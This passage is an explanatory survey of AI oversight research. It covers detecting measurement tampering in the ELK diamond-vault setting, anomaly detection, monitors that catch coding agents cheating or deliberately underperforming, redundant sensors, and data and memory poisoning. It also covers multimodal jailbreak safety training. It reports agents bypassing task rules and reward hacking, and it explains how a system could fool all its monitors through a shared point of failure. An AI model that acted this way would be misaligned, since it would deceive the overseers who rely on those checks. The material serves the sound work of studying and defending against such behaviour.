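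Christiano and colleagues constructed this example as a worst case, using a simplified account of how the model reasons. They say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would produce, so the example shows that a method could fail but not how often it would.

### Experiments on detecting tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault into one of four datasets for testing detectors. Each item is a short program in which a diamond starts in a vault, a protector and a robber act, and three checks then report on the vault. The training data had 5,000 easy programs, for which the checks were always right, and 20,000 harder ones. In 10 percent of the harder programs, all three checks wrongly indicated a diamond. The detectors never got the true answers for the harder programs.

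The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a real success higher than a faked one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

One of their methods uses failed tampering. When one check indicates a diamond and another doesn't, something unusual has probably happened. The researchers trained a probe to recognise a model's internal state in such cases, then applied it where all the checks agreed. This worked best on two of the other datasets, one of invented stories about an AI being audited and one of edited texts, but still did much worse than a classifier trained on the true answers. On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple ones, although the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to that classifier. On the last dataset, where the task was to judge whether code that passes its tests is correct, none of the new methods helped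 much. People or GPT-4 had created the discrepancies in all four datasets, so no model had learned to tamper through training.

A reliable detector would be very useful because developers could train a system to avoid whatever the detector finds. The companion post, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, calls this probably the most important and tractable part of the problem that Christiano and colleagues posed. But the approach assumes that the measurements are right whenever nobody interferes with them. That assumption is reasonable for checking whether a diamond is still in place, but much less so for judging whether a new school curriculum will serve children well in twenty years.

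Another approach searches for unusual internal states without specifying what tampering looks like. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies it to distinguishing a prediction that the diamond will stay in the vault from a prediction that it will only appear to stay. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested the approach on models trained to answer correctly when a question came with certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it came with others. Their detectors learned what was normal from easy, trusted questions. The best one had an average AUROC of 0.936 on a Mistral model but 0.791 on a Llama model, and no detector worked on every task.

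EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reported an earlier average of 0.95. Those models had seen only two names, so a detector could do well by flagging an unfamiliar name. Most tasks became harder when Johnston and colleagues used 16 names for each kind of behaviour. Following a faulty rule also differs greatly from tampering with a sensor, so these figures are probably better evidence of the method's weaknesses than of how well it would protect a vault.

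Evidence from working AI agents is closer to the real problem. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains 10,919 records of agents doing software and research tasks, including 103 in which an agent bypassed or ignored the rules of a task without being prompted to. The best AI monitor identified this kind of cheating with an AUROC of 0.96. With false alarms on 5 percent of honest runs, the best monitors caught 80 to 90 percent of the cheating and deliberate underperformance in the records METR reviewed.

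Those rates are less impressive if cheating is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs involve cheating, and a monitor catches 85 of them but also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest runs. Only about 15 percent of its 580 alarms are correct, and someone has to check them all. METR adds that many of the prompted examples were obvious, and that a real attempt might be subtler.

Monitors can also examine a model's internal states while it writes. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) did this for three families of models fine-tuned on varying amounts of cheating. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases caught, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. These scores were measured against GPT-4o's judgements, which can be wrong.

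The models used for such tests may be too easy to extract answers from. Finke (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argues that existing ones fall short in several respects, and trains new ones to withhold security flaws they have found when the overseer seems unaware of the flaws. Extracting the answer from the strongest of these is much harder than it was with earlier test models, so methods that worked on the earlier models need to be tested again.

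### Three cameras

A simpler remedy is to install more sensors. Suppose each of three cameras gives a wrong picture 5 percent of the time. If they fail independently, all three are wrong together with probability

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or once in 8,000 times. If all their failures have one cause, such as a shared power supply, all three are wrong 5 percent of the time, which is 400 times as often. A fourth camera on the same supply would change nothing.

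Real cameras usually fall in between. In the middle row below, a shared cause makes the cameras fail together 1 percent of the time, and separate faults bring each camera's total failure rate to 5 percent.

| Cause of failure | At least two cameras wrong | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each camera | 0.7% | 0.0125% |
| Partly shared | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Entirely shared | 5% | 5% |

Even a small shared cause accounts for nearly all the occasions when every camera is wrong.

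These figures cover only accidental errors. A capable system rewarded based on the cameras' images has an incentive to find something the cameras share, because interfering with it could make all three wrong at once. Search can also turn up plans that fool all three without any understanding of the cameras, just as a planner can exploit rare errors in its world model. Among 8,000 plans, about one would fool three independent cameras by chance and look like a success.

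Sensors of different kinds share fewer causes of failure than sensors of the same kind. A glass replica of a diamond would look the same as the original on any number of cameras, but a scale or a thermal sensor might detect the difference. This is a better argument for adding modalities than the hope that they will make a model more accurate in general. It holds only if the readings reach people by separate routes, since a single computer that collects them all would be another shared cause of failure.

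Software developers can create a second measurement by keeping some tests hidden. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating by coding agents, found only one case where an agent cheated on a clearly worded problem and its program still passed all the hidden tests. Using several reviewers can also provide redundancy. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, has three AI models score the transcript of each evaluation and pools their scores. If the models were trained on similar data, though, they may miss the same things.

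Whether a detector's errors are independent can matter more than how often it errs. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that simulated detectors with random errors performed at least as well in training as realistic detectors of equal or higher accuracy.

Nuclear inspectors face a physical version of this problem, because a country could alter the detectors that check its compliance. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) varies one detector's settings at random, records the results as a signature, and compares other detectors of the same type with that signature. Harmless differences in manufacture and wear also change the readings, so a strict comparison will raise false alarms, and loosening it may let tampering go unnoticed.

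Christiano and colleagues approve of having many independent sensors but argue against relying on them. The sensors may stop working against a sufficiently sophisticated system, and nobody can tell in advance when that will happen. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

### Altered and planted data

Even when a sensor works perfectly, its recordings can be false by the time a model trains on them. In the mixture formula from the discussion of self-training, successive models converge on whatever the supposedly real data contains. If 60 percent of falling glasses break, and somebody adds false recordings of unbroken glasses until they make up 5 percent of the collection, the models converge on a breakage rate of 57 percent. The effect is much larger for rare events. If a collection of a million recordings has 100 true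 recordings of some unusual fault and 300 false ones, three-quarters of the model's examples of that fault are false.

If developers know roughly how much of the data is false, they can correct for it. Suppose 20 percent of cars fail an emissions test, but garages change 30 percent of the failures to passes. The records show a failure rate of 14 percent, and dividing by 0.7 recovers the true rate, although it doesn't identify which cars failed. *Recursive Binary Identification under Data Tampering and Non-Persistent Excitation* (2025) applies a more elaborate version of this idea to vehicle emissions data. In its simulations, accuracy generally fell as tampering increased, but methods that included the probability of tampering consistently did better than those that ignored it.

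Another defence is to track where each item came from. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) compares defences for the stored notes that AI agents consult later. When the notes were filtered by content, attacks still succeeded 10.6 percent of the time on average across eight models, and on one model the filter flagged nothing. A defence based on each note's origin reduced the success rate to zero on the paper's main benchmark. It asked the user to confirm any important action that rested only on an untrusted, unsupported source. Training data is harder to protect this way because nobody can confirm a billion items individually, but developers could still give more weight to recordings from instruments they control.

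Accurate recordings can also mislead a system. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a camera-guided robot arm whose controlling model ignored a relevant written warning in one case and refused a harmless request because of irrelevant writing in another. Adding a step that judges whether what is in view matters to the task corrected both errors, but two demonstrations are too few to show how often it would work.

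### Safety training in other modalities

Each new type of input is also a new way to make a harmful request. Developers mostly use text to train language models to refuse such requests, and the refusals may not carry over to other types of input. The connector's vectors may be unlike any the model processed during safety training, and fine-tuning on pictures also changes the weights that its refusals of typed requests depend on.

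*AM3Safety* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies suggesting that models partly "forget" their safety training when developers add vision. The paper also found that models given extra safety training on single questions about images still produced harmful content at a noticeable rate in longer conversations.

Their remedy starts with about 500 examples, most of which teach the model to refuse and explain why. Reinforcement learning on whole conversations then rewards both safety and helpfulness. At each turn, the model writes eight responses and another model scores their safety. Turns where the scores vary widely get more weight, because the model is inconsistent there. Eight equally harmful responses would show no variation, so turns with a low average score get extra weight too.

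This lowered the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers by more than 10 percent on two models with about 7 billion parameters each, and their helpfulness improved. So developers can repair at least some of the weakness without making a model less useful. The training and tests used text and images. Sound needs separate tests, because a model that refuses a typed request may still answer the same request when it is spoken. Kulshreshtha and colleagues' experiment with replaced facts gives some reason to expect such gaps, since what the model learned from text often failed to carry over to spoken questions.
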